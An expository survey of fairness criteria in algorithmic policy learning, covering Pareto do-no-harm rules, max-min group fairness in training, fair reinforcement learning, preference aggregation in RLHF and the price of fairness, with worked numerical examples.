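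The simulation does give good support to the argument against limits. Viviano and Bradic tried four versions of the constrained approach, with strict and loose limits on the difference in award rates or in gains. With linear rules and with decision trees, all four left both men and women worse off than a rule that maximised the average of the two groups' welfare. With the cutoff rules of the student study, none of the four left both groups worse off.

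### Fair decisions and fair outcomes

Bian and colleagues put fairness first, in decisions and in outcomes. A *doubly fair* policy, one that is exactly fair in both ways, leaves the office almost no choice. Among people with given characteristics, let d₁ be women's average outcome minus men's if the office trains them all, and d₀ the same difference if it trains none of them. If the office trains both groups at the rate p, their outcomes are equal when

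p · d₁ + (1 − p) · d₀ = 0, so p = −d₀ / (d₁ − d₀).

This rate lies between 0 and 1 only if d₁ and d₀ have opposite signs or one of them is zero. So each set of characteristics has at most one doubly fair rate, unless d₁ and d₀ are both zero, in which case every rate is doubly fair.

Fair outcomes alone are easier to achieve, because the office may then train women and men at different rates. By varying a group's rate, it can bring that group's average outcome to any value between the averages with no one trained and with everyone trained. The conditions that Bian and colleagues prove amount to requiring that the two groups' ranges overlap. At the employment office, the men's range runs from $20,000 to $23,000 and the women's from $18,000 to $20,000, so they meet only at $20,000, where every woman trains and no man does.

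The uniqueness result means that efficiency plays no part in the choice when a doubly fair policy exists. If women earn $1,000 more than men when trained and $3,000 less when untrained, the office must train three quarters of each group. If trained men average $20,000 and untrained men $19,000, both groups then average $19,750. If there are places for everybody, training them all would raise the averages to $20,000 for men and $21,000 for women. The doubly fair policy turns away a quarter of the applicants and makes both groups worse off, which is the kind of result Viviano and Bradic set out to prevent.

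When no policy is fair in both decisions and outcomes, Bian and colleagues pick the policy with the best outcomes from a frontier whose axes are unfairness in decisions, Δ₁, and unfairness in outcomes, Δ₂, rather than the groups' welfares. Each measure is an average squared difference between women and men with the same characteristics.

### What weighted sums miss

To trace a frontier by weighting, an analyst minimises α · Δ₁ + (1 − α) · Δ₂ for many values of α. Bian and colleagues show, with an example of three policies, that this method can miss policies on the frontier.

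| Policy | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

None of the three is fairer than another on both counts, so all are on the frontier. Policy 2 has a lower weighted sum than policy 1 only if α is below 1/11, and a lower one than policy 3 only if α is above 4/19. No α does both. On a graph, policy 2 lies on the wrong side of the straight line between the other two. (In the model that Bian and colleagues state, policy 3's outcome figure should be 0.90, and weighting would then find policy 2. The three points still show how the problem arises.)

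Their remedy is to minimise the larger of α · Δ₁ and (1 − α) · Δ₂, then break ties by the smallest sum Δ₁ + Δ₂. At α = 0.6 the larger term is 0.28 for policy 1, 0.264 for policy 2 and 0.6 for policy 3, so the method chooses policy 2. It can find any policy on the frontier, whatever the frontier's shape.

Weighting group welfares can also miss policies on the frontier when the rules allow no lotteries. With lotteries, a planner can mix two policies and reach any point on the line between them, so no frontier policy can lie behind that line. The student study's table included only yes-or-no rules, so weighting could have missed some policies there. Viviano and Bradic report that allowing probabilities enlarged the frontier.

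### Insurance and training

Bian and colleagues tested their method on 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, 28 per cent of them women. The method decides whether to class each customer as high or low risk, and value is the insurer's premium income minus claims. The records contain no premiums, so the researchers generated them with a formula that includes a small difference by gender, which introduced some of the unfairness in the data.

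| Rule | Value | Unfairness in decisions | Unfairness in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Fair in decisions and outcomes | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Fair in decisions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Fair in outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The double method removes most of both kinds of unfairness and increases the insurer's loss by 0.78, or about 8 per cent. But Bian and colleagues define a customer's benefit as the negative of the insurer's value, so the average customer is 0.78 better off. "Efficiency" here means the insurer's income, and the do-no-harm argument is much weaker when what the decision-maker gives up goes to the people the rule is meant to protect.

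Their test on the entrepreneurship data is more informative. They capped admissions there because the best policy without a cap was to admit everyone, which is perfectly fair in decisions. With the cap, 22 per cent of applicants were in start-ups under the double method, and its unfairness scores were 0.09 for decisions and 0.06 for outcomes.

A version of Viviano and Bradic's method that aimed only at fair decisions scored 0.00 and 0.02, which was fairer on both counts, so a planner who strictly put fairness first would have to reject the double method's policy. But under the fairer rule only 15 per cent of applicants would work in start-ups. The double method could choose its better policy because it accepts any policy close enough to the fairness frontier. With the constant used for the insurance data, the tolerance for 335 applicants would be about 0.26, several times larger than the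 scores being compared. I think the good result came more from this tolerance than from the order of priority.

 

### When one decision reaches both groups

An office that hands out training places can help women without affecting men, but an environmental regulator often can't help poor communities without affecting rich ones, because the wind carries a power plant's pollution to both. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*. "Bipartite" means that the regulator treats one kind of thing (plants) and measures outcomes in another (communities), and "interference" means that treating one plant affects many communities.

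The treatment is a scrubber, which removes at least 90 per cent of a coal plant's sulphur dioxide. Kim and colleagues used 2005 data on 459 plants and on deaths among 2.2 million people in 35,036 postal areas, all enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They used an atmospheric model to estimate how much pollution travels from each plant to each area. The high-poverty group is the quarter of areas where the largest share of Medicare members also qualify for Medicaid. Equipping every plant with a scrubber would cost about $48.8 billion.

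Kim and colleagues adapt the do-no-harm rule by searching the frontier, within a budget, for the policy with the smallest gap between the groups' benefits. They estimate that 99 per cent of scrubbers would reduce deaths, but that the low-poverty group would benefit more. The fair policy narrowed the gap and lowered the low-poverty group's benefit compared with the policy that saved the most lives.

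They then required the low-poverty group to benefit at least as much as it would from the life-saving policy at a given budget.

| Budget that sets the floor | Smallest tested budget that met it with a fair policy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of full cost ($9.8 billion) | 30% ($14.6 billion) | $4.9 billion |
| 50% ($24.4 billion) | 60% ($29.3 billion) | $4.9 billion |

Despite the extra spending, the gap between the groups was larger with the floor than under the fair policy without it. Kim and colleagues tested budgets mostly in steps of ten percentage points, so the true extra cost could be lower than $4.9 billion.

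Some of their results are hard to reconcile with the rule they start from. Starting with no scrubbers, they found no fair policy on the frontier at 10 per cent of full cost. But if an analyst draws the frontier among policies the budget can pay for, some policy on it must have the smallest gap. Their formula treats the budget as a separate condition, so the program may have compared cheap policies with a frontier that only a larger budget could reach. They also conclude that reaching fairness requires treating less. If that means leaving money unspent when nearly every scrubber saves lives, the policy harms both groups to get a smaller gap.

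### Small losses and large gains

The do-no-harm rule gives efficiency absolute priority, so it rules out even a tiny loss to both groups in return for a large gain in equality. How serious this is depends on the measure of unfairness.

If fairness is measured by the gap between group utilities, a tiny loss per person can't produce a large gain in fairness. When each member of the better-off group loses $5 and the other group gains nothing, the gap narrows by at most $5. The loss can look small only when it is averaged over the whole population and the better-off group is a small minority. In that case, the usual objection to levelling down applies in full.

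The objection to the do-no-harm rule is stronger when the unfairness is in the decisions themselves. Suppose an office has plenty of places on two courses. The computer course adds $3,010 to a man's earnings and $2,000 to a woman's, and the vocational course adds $3,000 and $2,010. Sending every man to the computer course and every woman to the vocational one is best for both groups, so it is the only policy on the frontier. Assigning everyone by coin toss would end the segregation completely and cost each person $5 on average, but the rule forbids it.

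Viviano and Bradic could borrow O'Neill's reply to the levelling-down objection and count any harm that segregation does to women's standing as a loss in women's welfare. If that loss is more than $5, the coin toss belongs on the frontier, though earnings records will rarely show the harm. A more practical reply is to use the allowance λ/√n, which is meant to absorb sampling error and shrinks as records accumulate. A planner could instead fix it at, say, $10 per person and accept any policy that close to the frontier. The planner would then have to decide how much welfare to give up for equality, a choice the method was designed to avoid.

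Putting Pareto efficiency before equity can also produce a cycle, in which policy A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. *Efficiency first or equity first?* (Tadenuma, 2002) shows this and also that putting equity first never produces a cycle.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30,000 | $26,000 | $4,000 |
| Y | $28,000 | $26,000 | $2,000 |
| Z | $25,000 | $28,000 | $3,000 |

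The planner prefers policy X to policy Y because group A does better under X and group B does no worse. The planner prefers Y to policy Z because neither is better for both groups and Y has the smaller gap between them. The planner prefers Z to X for the same reason, which completes a cycle. Viviano and Bradic assume that the planner's preferences are transitive, but no transitive preference fits their other conditions in this example.

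Their procedure still chooses a policy. It discards Y, which is not on the frontier, and picks Z over X. But if X became unavailable, Y would be on the frontier and the planner would switch from Z to Y, even though X was never the chosen policy. A lottery solves the problem in this example. Drawing X with probability 3/7 and Z with probability 4/7 gives each group about $27,100, which beats all three policies.

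Putting equity first avoids the cycle by ranking Y above Z and Z above X. It therefore also ranks Y above X, even though X is better for group A and no worse for group B. Tadenuma's *Choice-Consistent Resolutions of the Efficiency-Equity Trade-Off* states the equity-first principle as selecting from the equitable allocations if there are any, which does not rule out waste.

### Limits set by law

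A planner may have no choice about some constraints, so Viviano and Bradic remove unlawful rules before drawing the frontier. "Do no harm" then means no avoidable harm among the policies the law permits. They prove that their policy is then never more unfair than the one that maximises average welfare under the same constraints.

The lawful frontier can fall well short of the unrestricted one. In the student study, suppose the law forbade the use of gender and required women to gain at least as much as men. The lawful rule with the highest average would then put 33.1 per cent of women and 26.5 per cent of men in start-ups, and an unlawful rule would do better for both groups. The do-no-harm rule cannot fix this, because it takes the law as given.

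The allocation therefore depends on whether an equality requirement counts as law or as one of the planner's own aims. In the example of the two courses, an office whose own policy favours equal access must still send every man to one course and every woman to the other, over a difference of $5. Under the same method, the office must mix men and women if a statute requires equal access.

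## How is the worst-off group's utility maximised in training?

Maximising the worst-off group's utility is a simple goal, but it is harder to train for than a high average. Ordinary training adjusts a policy in small steps, and every record has some influence. Under max-min fairness, only the worst-off group's records count, and a small adjustment can change which group is worst off. Researchers usually handle this by turning the problem into a game between two simulated players.

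### A learner and a regulator

Give each group a weight λ_s, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1. Then

max_π min_s V_s(π) = max_π min_λ Σ_s λ_s · V_s(π).

The two sides are equal because an opponent who wants the weighted sum to be small will put all the weight on the group with the lowest utility. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, call the player who picks the policy the learner and the player who sets the weights the regulator. In each round the learner finds the policy with the highest weighted sum, which ordinary training software can do. The regulator then cuts each group's weight according to how well the group did,

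λ_s ← λ_s · e^(−η · V_s(π)),

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. This is the *multiplicative-weights* rule, and η sets how strongly the regulator reacts. (Diana and colleagues work with error rates, so the sign in their exponent is positive.)

The capacity example shows how the rounds go. There are places for 40 per cent of the people in two equal groups, and each place is worth 0.6 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. For given weights, the learner gives every place to group 0 if 0.6λ₀ is larger than 0.2λ₁, that is, if λ₀ is above a quarter, and to group 1 otherwise. With η at about 4.33, a utility of 0.16 halves a group's weight and a utility of 0.48 divides it by eight.

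| Round | λ₀, λ₁ | Who gets the places | V₀, V₁ in this round | Average V₀, V₁ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | Group 0 | 0.48, 0 | 0.48, 0 |
| 2 | 1/9, 8/9 | Group 1 | 0, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.08 |
| 3 | 1/5, 4/5 | Group 1 | 0, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.107 |
| 4 | 1/3, 2/3 | Group 0 | 0.48, 0 | 0.24, 0.08 |

After round 4 the regulator's weights are 1/17 and 16/17. The next three rounds go to group 1 and the one after that to group 0, and this pattern repeats every four rounds. After 103 rounds the averages are 0.121 and 0.120, close to the max-min value of 0.12 for each group.

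The policy from each round leaves one group with nothing, so the office has to use the average of the rounds instead of the last policy. Diana and colleagues prove that with K groups and utilities between 0 and 1, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring the lowest group utility to within ε of the best possible. For ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds with two groups and about 35,000 with 1,024 groups. The number of rounds grows slowly as groups are added, but each round is a complete training run.

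### Why the answer can be a random mixture

The game's solution is to follow the first policy 25 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. In the capacity example, the office can merge the two into one lottery that treats 20 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1. Software that must give each applicant a yes or no often can't merge its policies this way, so Diana and colleagues' program returns the models from all the rounds, with instructions to pick one at random.

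Setting the right weights once would not remove the need for averaging, because at weights of 1/4 and 3/4 every way of filling the places ties at 0.12. The policies on the employment office's frontier tied at one weight in the same way.

The timing of the random draw also matters. If the office draws afresh for each applicant, the group averages come out close to 0.12. If it draws once for a whole year's intake, group 1 has a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing that year, although the policy was fair before the draw. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* gives a remedy for planners who set each group a minimum. The program penalises any shortfall below the minimum and gives no credit for a surplus, so a good result under one policy cannot cancel a bad result under another.

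### Training without knowing the groups

Most of this research trains models to predict something, such as the next word or a diagnosis, and measures a group's utility by how accurate the predictions are for its members. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

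Training for the lowest average error can create a feedback loop. A speech recogniser trained this way may work badly for people with a minority accent. If some of them stop using it, the next version learns from fewer of their recordings and works even worse for them.

Their simplest example has two equally large groups, one of which wants the answer −1 and the other +1. The program must give everybody the same number, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the one they wanted. Answering 0 gives the lowest average loss and treats the groups alike. Now suppose that a user with loss x stays with probability e^(−x), while new users join both groups at a steady rate. If one group is 1 per cent above its usual size and the other 1 per cent below, the best average answer moves slightly towards the larger group, more of the smaller group leave, and the imbalance grows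 by about 10 per cent in each round, so the fair answer of 0 does not last.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to protect every group of at least a chosen size, whoever its members are. Each group corresponds to a reweighting of the data that puts all the weight on its members. So if the program keeps the loss low under every reweighting within a certain distance of the original data, it also keeps the loss low for every group of at least the chosen size. In practice, the program ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold, and for the others it counts the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold.

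Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on software that suggests the next word as people type, trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowd workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the software from 1 to 5, and reported whether they would keep using it. The researchers then simulated how user numbers would change. Compared with training for the lowest average loss, the method raised median satisfaction among the minority from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. The workers did not have to speak the dialect they were typing, so the ratings show how well the software completes a dialect, not what its speakers think of it.

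The guarantee is also loose, because the examples with the highest losses may not belong to any recognisably disadvantaged group. Faulty or malicious records can also look like a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, admissions or criminal justice.

Later methods that don't use group labels look for neglected people in other ways. Lahoti and co-authors (2020) train one model to find the kinds of people for whom another does badly. Liu and co-authors (2021) train one model, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) continues this line of work. None of these methods gives an official the evidence about a named group that discrimination law usually requires.

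### When the model fits everybody's training data

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained large neural networks to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, using training data with group labels. This is called *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Their algorithm slightly adjusts both the network and the weight on each group's loss after every few examples, so it takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training. They found that an earlier method, which put all the weight on whichever group was currently worst off, was unstable.

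In one test, the network had to classify celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark. The four groups were the combinations of hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, so a network could do well on average by using gender as a clue to hair colour. The penalty in the table is a standard way to help keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

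| Penalty | Training minimises | Worst group, training photos | Worst group, new photos | Everyone, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average loss | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Worst group's loss | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong | Average loss | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Strong | Worst group's loss | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |

With the ordinary penalty, the network was large enough to fit nearly every training photograph in every group, so all the groups' training losses were close to zero and the regulator had no worst-off group to favour. The large gap appeared only on new photographs. The choice of objective mattered only with the strong penalty, which stopped the network from fitting every training photograph and so forced it to fit some of them worse.

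A stronger penalty is not always the best remedy. When models were trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, a stronger penalty gave no improvement, but stopping training early raised the worst group's accuracy under group DRO from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent. On photographs of birds, even with the ordinary penalty and a perfect fit to the training data, group DRO reached 76.9 per cent for the worst group, against 60.0 per cent for training to minimise average loss.

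This overfitting is worse for smaller groups, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of examples and C is a constant the analyst chooses. A small group then counts as worse off than its training loss suggests. The change raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on the bird dataset and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on the celebrity dataset. An office that learns a max-min policy from only a few files on a small group risks the same overfitting.

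### Fair and efficient at once

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, choose the model with the smallest worst-group loss from the Pareto frontier, the set of models under which no group can gain without another losing.

They also show that a model which gives every group the same loss never does better for any group than the minimax model. Suppose the equal-loss model gives every group a loss of 0.4. The minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group loss, so none of its groups has a loss above 0.4. Anyone who insists on equality can therefore start from the minimax model and openly level down, raising the losses of the better-off groups until all are equal.

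Martinez and colleagues' most striking result comes from using doctors' and nurses' notes to predict whether patients in intensive care would die. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 19.0 per cent under ordinary training to 72.6 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 89.5 to 76.2 per cent. But the eight groups were defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. A program that predicts survival for nearly everybody is right most of the time but wrong about most of the patients who die, so much of the gain probably came from correcting that error rather than closing a gap between old and young or white and nonwhite patients. When the task was to predict income and the groups were women and men, accuracy for men, the worse-off group, rose only from 80.5 to 81.3 per cent.

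Their algorithm had no proof of how fast it converges, and it assumed more knowledge of the data than analysts usually have. Diana and colleagues filled that gap a few months later with a method that treats training as a game. The method also allows overlapping groups, so a regulator can protect women, Black people and Black women at the same time.

On records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, the minimax model's error rate was about 32.5 per cent for the worst-off group and as low as 29.5 per cent for others. A model trained to equalise error rates was worse for every group, with rates between 38 and 39 per cent. All these rates were measured on the training data. The proof assumes that the learner can find the best model for any set of weights. That holds for linear regression but not for yes-or-no decisions, where the software has to use an approximation.

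Diana and colleagues offer a relaxed version for planners who find that strict max-min raises the overall error too much. The planner caps each group's error and minimises the overall error under the cap. In the Florida data, the most accurate model wrongly flagged about 37 per cent of the defendants in the worst-affected group who did not reoffend. Capping that rate at 5 per cent gave an overall error of 39 per cent. Bringing it to zero raised the overall error to 44 per cent, because the model then predicted that nobody would reoffend.

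### Collecting more data where it is needed

Weights can increase a small group's influence on training, but they add no information about the group. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) leaves weights out of the formula. At each step, the program finds the group that is currently worst off, draws one example from it and updates the model on that example. The paper's accelerated version converges to the solution at a rate of about 1/T after T steps, compared with 1/√T for the game.

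*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to collecting new data on a fixed budget. In each round, the program draws two new examples from the group whose error could plausibly be highest, given the uncertainty in the measurements. It uses one example for training and the other for measuring the group's error. If some group has very few examples so far, the program draws from that group instead.

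The best mixture of training data can be far from equal. In one simulation, the two classes lie twice as far apart in one group as in the other, which makes that group easier to classify. The worst-off group did best when only about 23 per cent of the training data came from the easier group.

Cousins, in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner’s Problem*, gives a formula for how much one more example from group i improves what the planner knows about the objective. It is approximately

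(ε_i · w_i / 2m_i) · (R_i / M)^(p−1).

Here m_i is the number of examples from the group so far, ε_i the margin of error on its loss, w_i its weight, R_i its average loss and M the overall loss. The power p runs from 1, for a planner who cares about the average, to infinity, for one who cares only about the worst-off group. At p = 1 the last factor equals 1, and the planner should study groups that are large or poorly measured. For a group with half the overall loss, this factor is 1/2 at p = 2 and 1/512 at p = 10. As p approaches infinity, only examples from the worst-off group remain useful.

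A max-min planner who always samples from the group that looks worst off can go wrong early on, when chance largely decides which group that is. Shekhar and colleagues guard against this by allowing for uncertainty and forcing the program to sample every group. Their analysis also assumes that the best model for one group always does worse on the others, which they note may not hold if one group is much easier than another. The program would then draw most of its samples from the harder group even if more examples no longer helped that group. Using regret avoids this kind of problem.

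### Decisions that follow one another

When a bank rejects an applicant, it changes that person's credit score, which affects the next decision. *Reinforcement learning* trains software to make sequences of decisions like these, in which an action brings a reward and also changes the situation. A group's utility is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

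Averaging also matters in planning. Cousins and colleagues consider a program that repeatedly chooses between one action that rewards only the first group and another that rewards only the second. Policy iteration, a standard planning method, picks the best next action on the assumption that the current policy will continue afterwards. If the current policy always favours the first group, the method switches to favouring the second, and in the next step it switches back. When the discount factor γ is at least ½ and the program starts by always favouring one group, it alternates forever and never finds the optimal policy, which is to choose between the actions by tossing a coin.

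The fair choice also depends on what happened before. Suppose the first group receives a bonus of 1 at the start, and γ is 0.9. The program must then favour the second group with a probability of about 56 per cent in every later decision to give both groups a total of 5. If the bonus had gone to the second group, the figure would be 44 per cent. So an auditor cannot judge whether a decision was fair by looking at it alone, and even a record of all the decisions is not enough without the probabilities used to make them.

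Exploration is also harder. Cousins and colleagues give an example in which a third action gives each group two thirds of the reward from its favourite action. A program exploring on behalf of one group would rarely try the third action, because that group has a better one. Exploring for each group in turn would therefore also miss the best compromise.

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) uses an equal-utility constraint instead of max-min. The program must keep the gap between any two groups' total rewards below a limit in every episode, even while it is still learning how its environment works. To check a policy, it compares an optimistic estimate for one group with a pessimistic one for the other. If the estimates for two groups are 10 and 9, each give or take 1, the true gap could be as large as 3, so the program allows the policy only if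 the limit is at least 3. Until its estimates are good enough, it uses a policy that is known to be fair, such as lending to everybody. Satija and colleagues prove that with high probability the program never breaks the limit. In a lending simulation, a program that ignored the uncertainty in its estimates earned more but broke the limit many times.

The method needs that starting policy to be fair with some margin. It can also level down, as Satija and colleagues acknowledge, making one group worse off without helping the other. In a toy example, two groups cross a set of rooms and one keeps slipping off course. The fair policy sends the other group on a longer route so that both arrive at about the same time. A max-min planner would have no reason to slow that group down.

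*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* returns to max-min, with groups formed by every combination of a set of attributes. Updating a weight for each group would take too long, so in each round the regulator searches for the group doing worst. Standard optimisation methods can attempt this search without listing the groups. The experiment was much smaller than the theory allows, with three groups on an invented network. It also used a simpler algorithm, which is certain to converge but could take extremely long in the worst case. Without constraints, the program moved to a highly rewarded point and stayed there. With a minimum reward for each group, it spread its visits over nearly the whole network, and its total reward fell as the minimum rose.

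That minimum applies to a group's total reward, not its average per member. In the experiment, one group consisted of a single point in the network, and the program had to visit it very often to match the other groups' totals.

### Language models and people who disagree

Developers of language models such as chatbots use a form of reinforcement learning, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to make the answers more like what people want. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to give each answer a score r. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the model assumes that people prefer the first with probability

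e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that one reward model cannot represent groups who want different things. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20 per cent choose A with probability 0.2. Together they choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A single reward model fitted to those choices scores A about 1.15 higher than B. This understates the majority's preference, since a model fitted to the majority alone would score A 2.20 higher, and reverses the minority's, since a model fitted to the minority alone would score A 1.39 lower.

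Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error. For a group that makes up a share p of the people giving feedback, the bound is proportional to 1 − p and to how distinctive the group's preferences are. In the example, it is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. A similar bound holds for how much reward the group loses compared with a language model trained for it alone, and more feedback does not remove this loss.

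In one example using film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

Chakraborty and colleagues' method groups people by their preferences. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best explains their choices, refits the models and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. They report that it outperformed existing methods on GPT-2, a small language model, and on the larger Tulu2-7B.

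The film reviews make an easy test, however, because a short positive review satisfies both groups. If one group wanted long reviews and the other short ones, no single model could please both, and max-min would produce a compromise that neither group likes much. Chakraborty and colleagues mention training a separate model for each kind of user as an alternative, which avoids the compromise.

A more basic difficulty is that max-min compares the groups' levels of reward, which cannot be inferred from people's choices. Adding 5 to all of the minority's scores changes none of the predicted choices, because the 5 cancels in the formula. But it could turn the minority from the worst-off group into the best-off one, and training would then serve the majority. The developers need some other reason to treat a score of 0 as equally bad for both groups. Minimising the largest regret would avoid this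 problem, because the added 5 cancels there too, and the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues is stated in terms of regret.

Groups formed by sorting people by their choices, like those that Cai and colleagues' program learns, need not match women and men. A model that is max-min fair between clusters of similar tastes may therefore still serve women worse than men. A developer who wants to protect women has to know which comparisons came from women.

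## How much welfare do the criteria cost?

An office that puts fairness first gives up some welfare, and the people who pay for its programmes will want to know how much. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the sacrifice as a share of the highest total utility the office could have reached:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair policy) / highest total.

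Air traffic prompted their work. In the year to September 2008, delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion. Researchers had designed flight schedules that would have cut the total cost, but hardly any were used, ostensibly because some airlines would have lost out.

The percentage loss in welfare depends on the baseline from which utility is measured. At the employment office, training every woman first lowers average income from $20,800 to $20,600, a loss of 1 per cent. But people would have averaged $19,600 without the course. Counting only gains above that amount, the average falls from $1,200 to $1,000, a loss of 17 per cent. Gains are the better measure of the loss because they exclude income people would have had anyway, so the examples below set utility without the programme to zero.

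Researchers in fair division usually state the welfare loss as a ratio, the highest total welfare divided by the fair total. A ratio of R means that fairness loses a share 1 − 1/R of the highest total, so a ratio of 2 means a loss of half. The figures below are shares unless marked as ratios.

### The worst case for parties with equal stakes

Bertsimas and colleagues looked for the largest possible welfare loss in any problem with n parties, where a party can be a person, an airline or a whole group. They assumed that the planner knows everyone's utility and that the attainable combinations of utilities form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two attainable combinations is also attainable. Lotteries guarantee this. At first, they also assumed that each party would have the same utility if the planner served it alone.

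Under these assumptions max-min fairness costs at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²,

and *proportional fairness*, which maximises the product of the utilities and so is another name for maximising Nash welfare, costs at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

The first bound is *tight* for every n, meaning that some problem loses that much. The second is tight only when n is a square number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives tight bounds for the other values of n, and the last column of the table follows from its formulas.

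| Parties | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

The full 11.1 per cent loss occurs in a small example. Two groups of 100 people want a course that benefits everybody equally, but it costs $1,000 for a member of group A and $2,000 for a member of group B, who needs an interpreter. The budget is $200,000. The office can train the most people, 150, by taking all of group A and half of group B. Under max-min fairness, it trains two thirds of each group, about 133 people, which is a ninth fewer. Proportional fairness gives the same allocation as training the most people, because moving money to group B would lower A's utility by the same percentage as it raised B's, which would not increase the product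 of the two.

To prove that two parties can't lose more than a ninth of the highest possible total utility, we scale the utilities so that each party's best is 1. We write φ for the highest utility that both can reach at once, so the fair total is at least 2φ. The planner can toss a coin to decide which party gets 1 and which gets nothing. Each party then expects ½, so φ is at least ½.

Now draw the attainable combinations as a shape, with one party's utility on each axis. No combination is better than (φ, φ) for both parties, and the shape is convex, so there is a straight line through (φ, φ) with the whole shape on one side of it:

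γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ ≤ φ, with γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

The combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the shape, so neither weight can exceed φ, and therefore neither can be less than 1 − φ. The largest total that the line permits gives 1 to the party with the smaller weight, say the first, and (φ − γ₁)/(1 − γ₁) to the other. That second number is largest when γ₁ is as small as it can be, 1 − φ, and then it equals 2 − 1/φ. So the highest total is at most 3 − 1/φ, and the fair total is at least

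2φ / (3 − 1/φ)

of it. This fraction is smallest at φ = 2/3, where it equals 8/9. In the example, both groups do reach 2/3 together.

With two groups, then, fairness reduces welfare only slightly, even in the worst case. But the bounds in the table rise quickly with the number of parties, and an office that splits people by gender and five age bands has ten. Both bounds approach 100 per cent as the number of parties grows.

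### Why unequal stakes cost more

Economists often treat utility as only a ranking of options, so they can rescale it to make each party's highest utility 1. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that this rescaling isn't harmless when the unit has its own meaning, as with money, minutes of delay or years of healthy life. Its main example is kidney transplants. In the United States in 2021, 43,617 patients joined the waiting list and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants.

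In an invented example, 100 kidneys are available for 100 younger and 100 older patients. A transplant would give each younger patient ten healthy years and each older patient five. The younger group could gain at most 1,000 healthy years and the older group at most 500, in each case by receiving all the kidneys.

| Rule | Kidneys for younger patients | Kidneys for older patients | Years gained | Loss |
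|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most years | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | none |
| Equal chance of a kidney | 50 | 50 | 750 | 25% |
| Max-min on years gained | 33 | 67 | 667 | 33% |

The second rule is envy-free, because every patient wants a kidney and both groups get them at the same rate. It is also max-min fair as Bertsimas and colleagues define it, because they divide each party's utility by that party's own maximum before comparing, and each group gets half of its maximum. For two parties whose stakes differ by a factor of two, the tight bound on the welfare loss under this definition is 25 per cent, which the example reaches. The 2011 formula for unequal stakes guarantees a share of maximum welfare equal to 4n/(n + 1)² times the average stake divided by the largest, which allows a loss of 33 per cent here.

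Under the scaled version, a fair policy gives every party at least 1/n of its maximum in expectation, because the planner could instead hold a lottery in which each of the n parties has an equal chance of being served as if it were alone. The loss therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/n of the total. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* proves that the worst case approaches this limit for both criteria when one party's stake is much larger than all the others. For two parties, the limit is half of the total.

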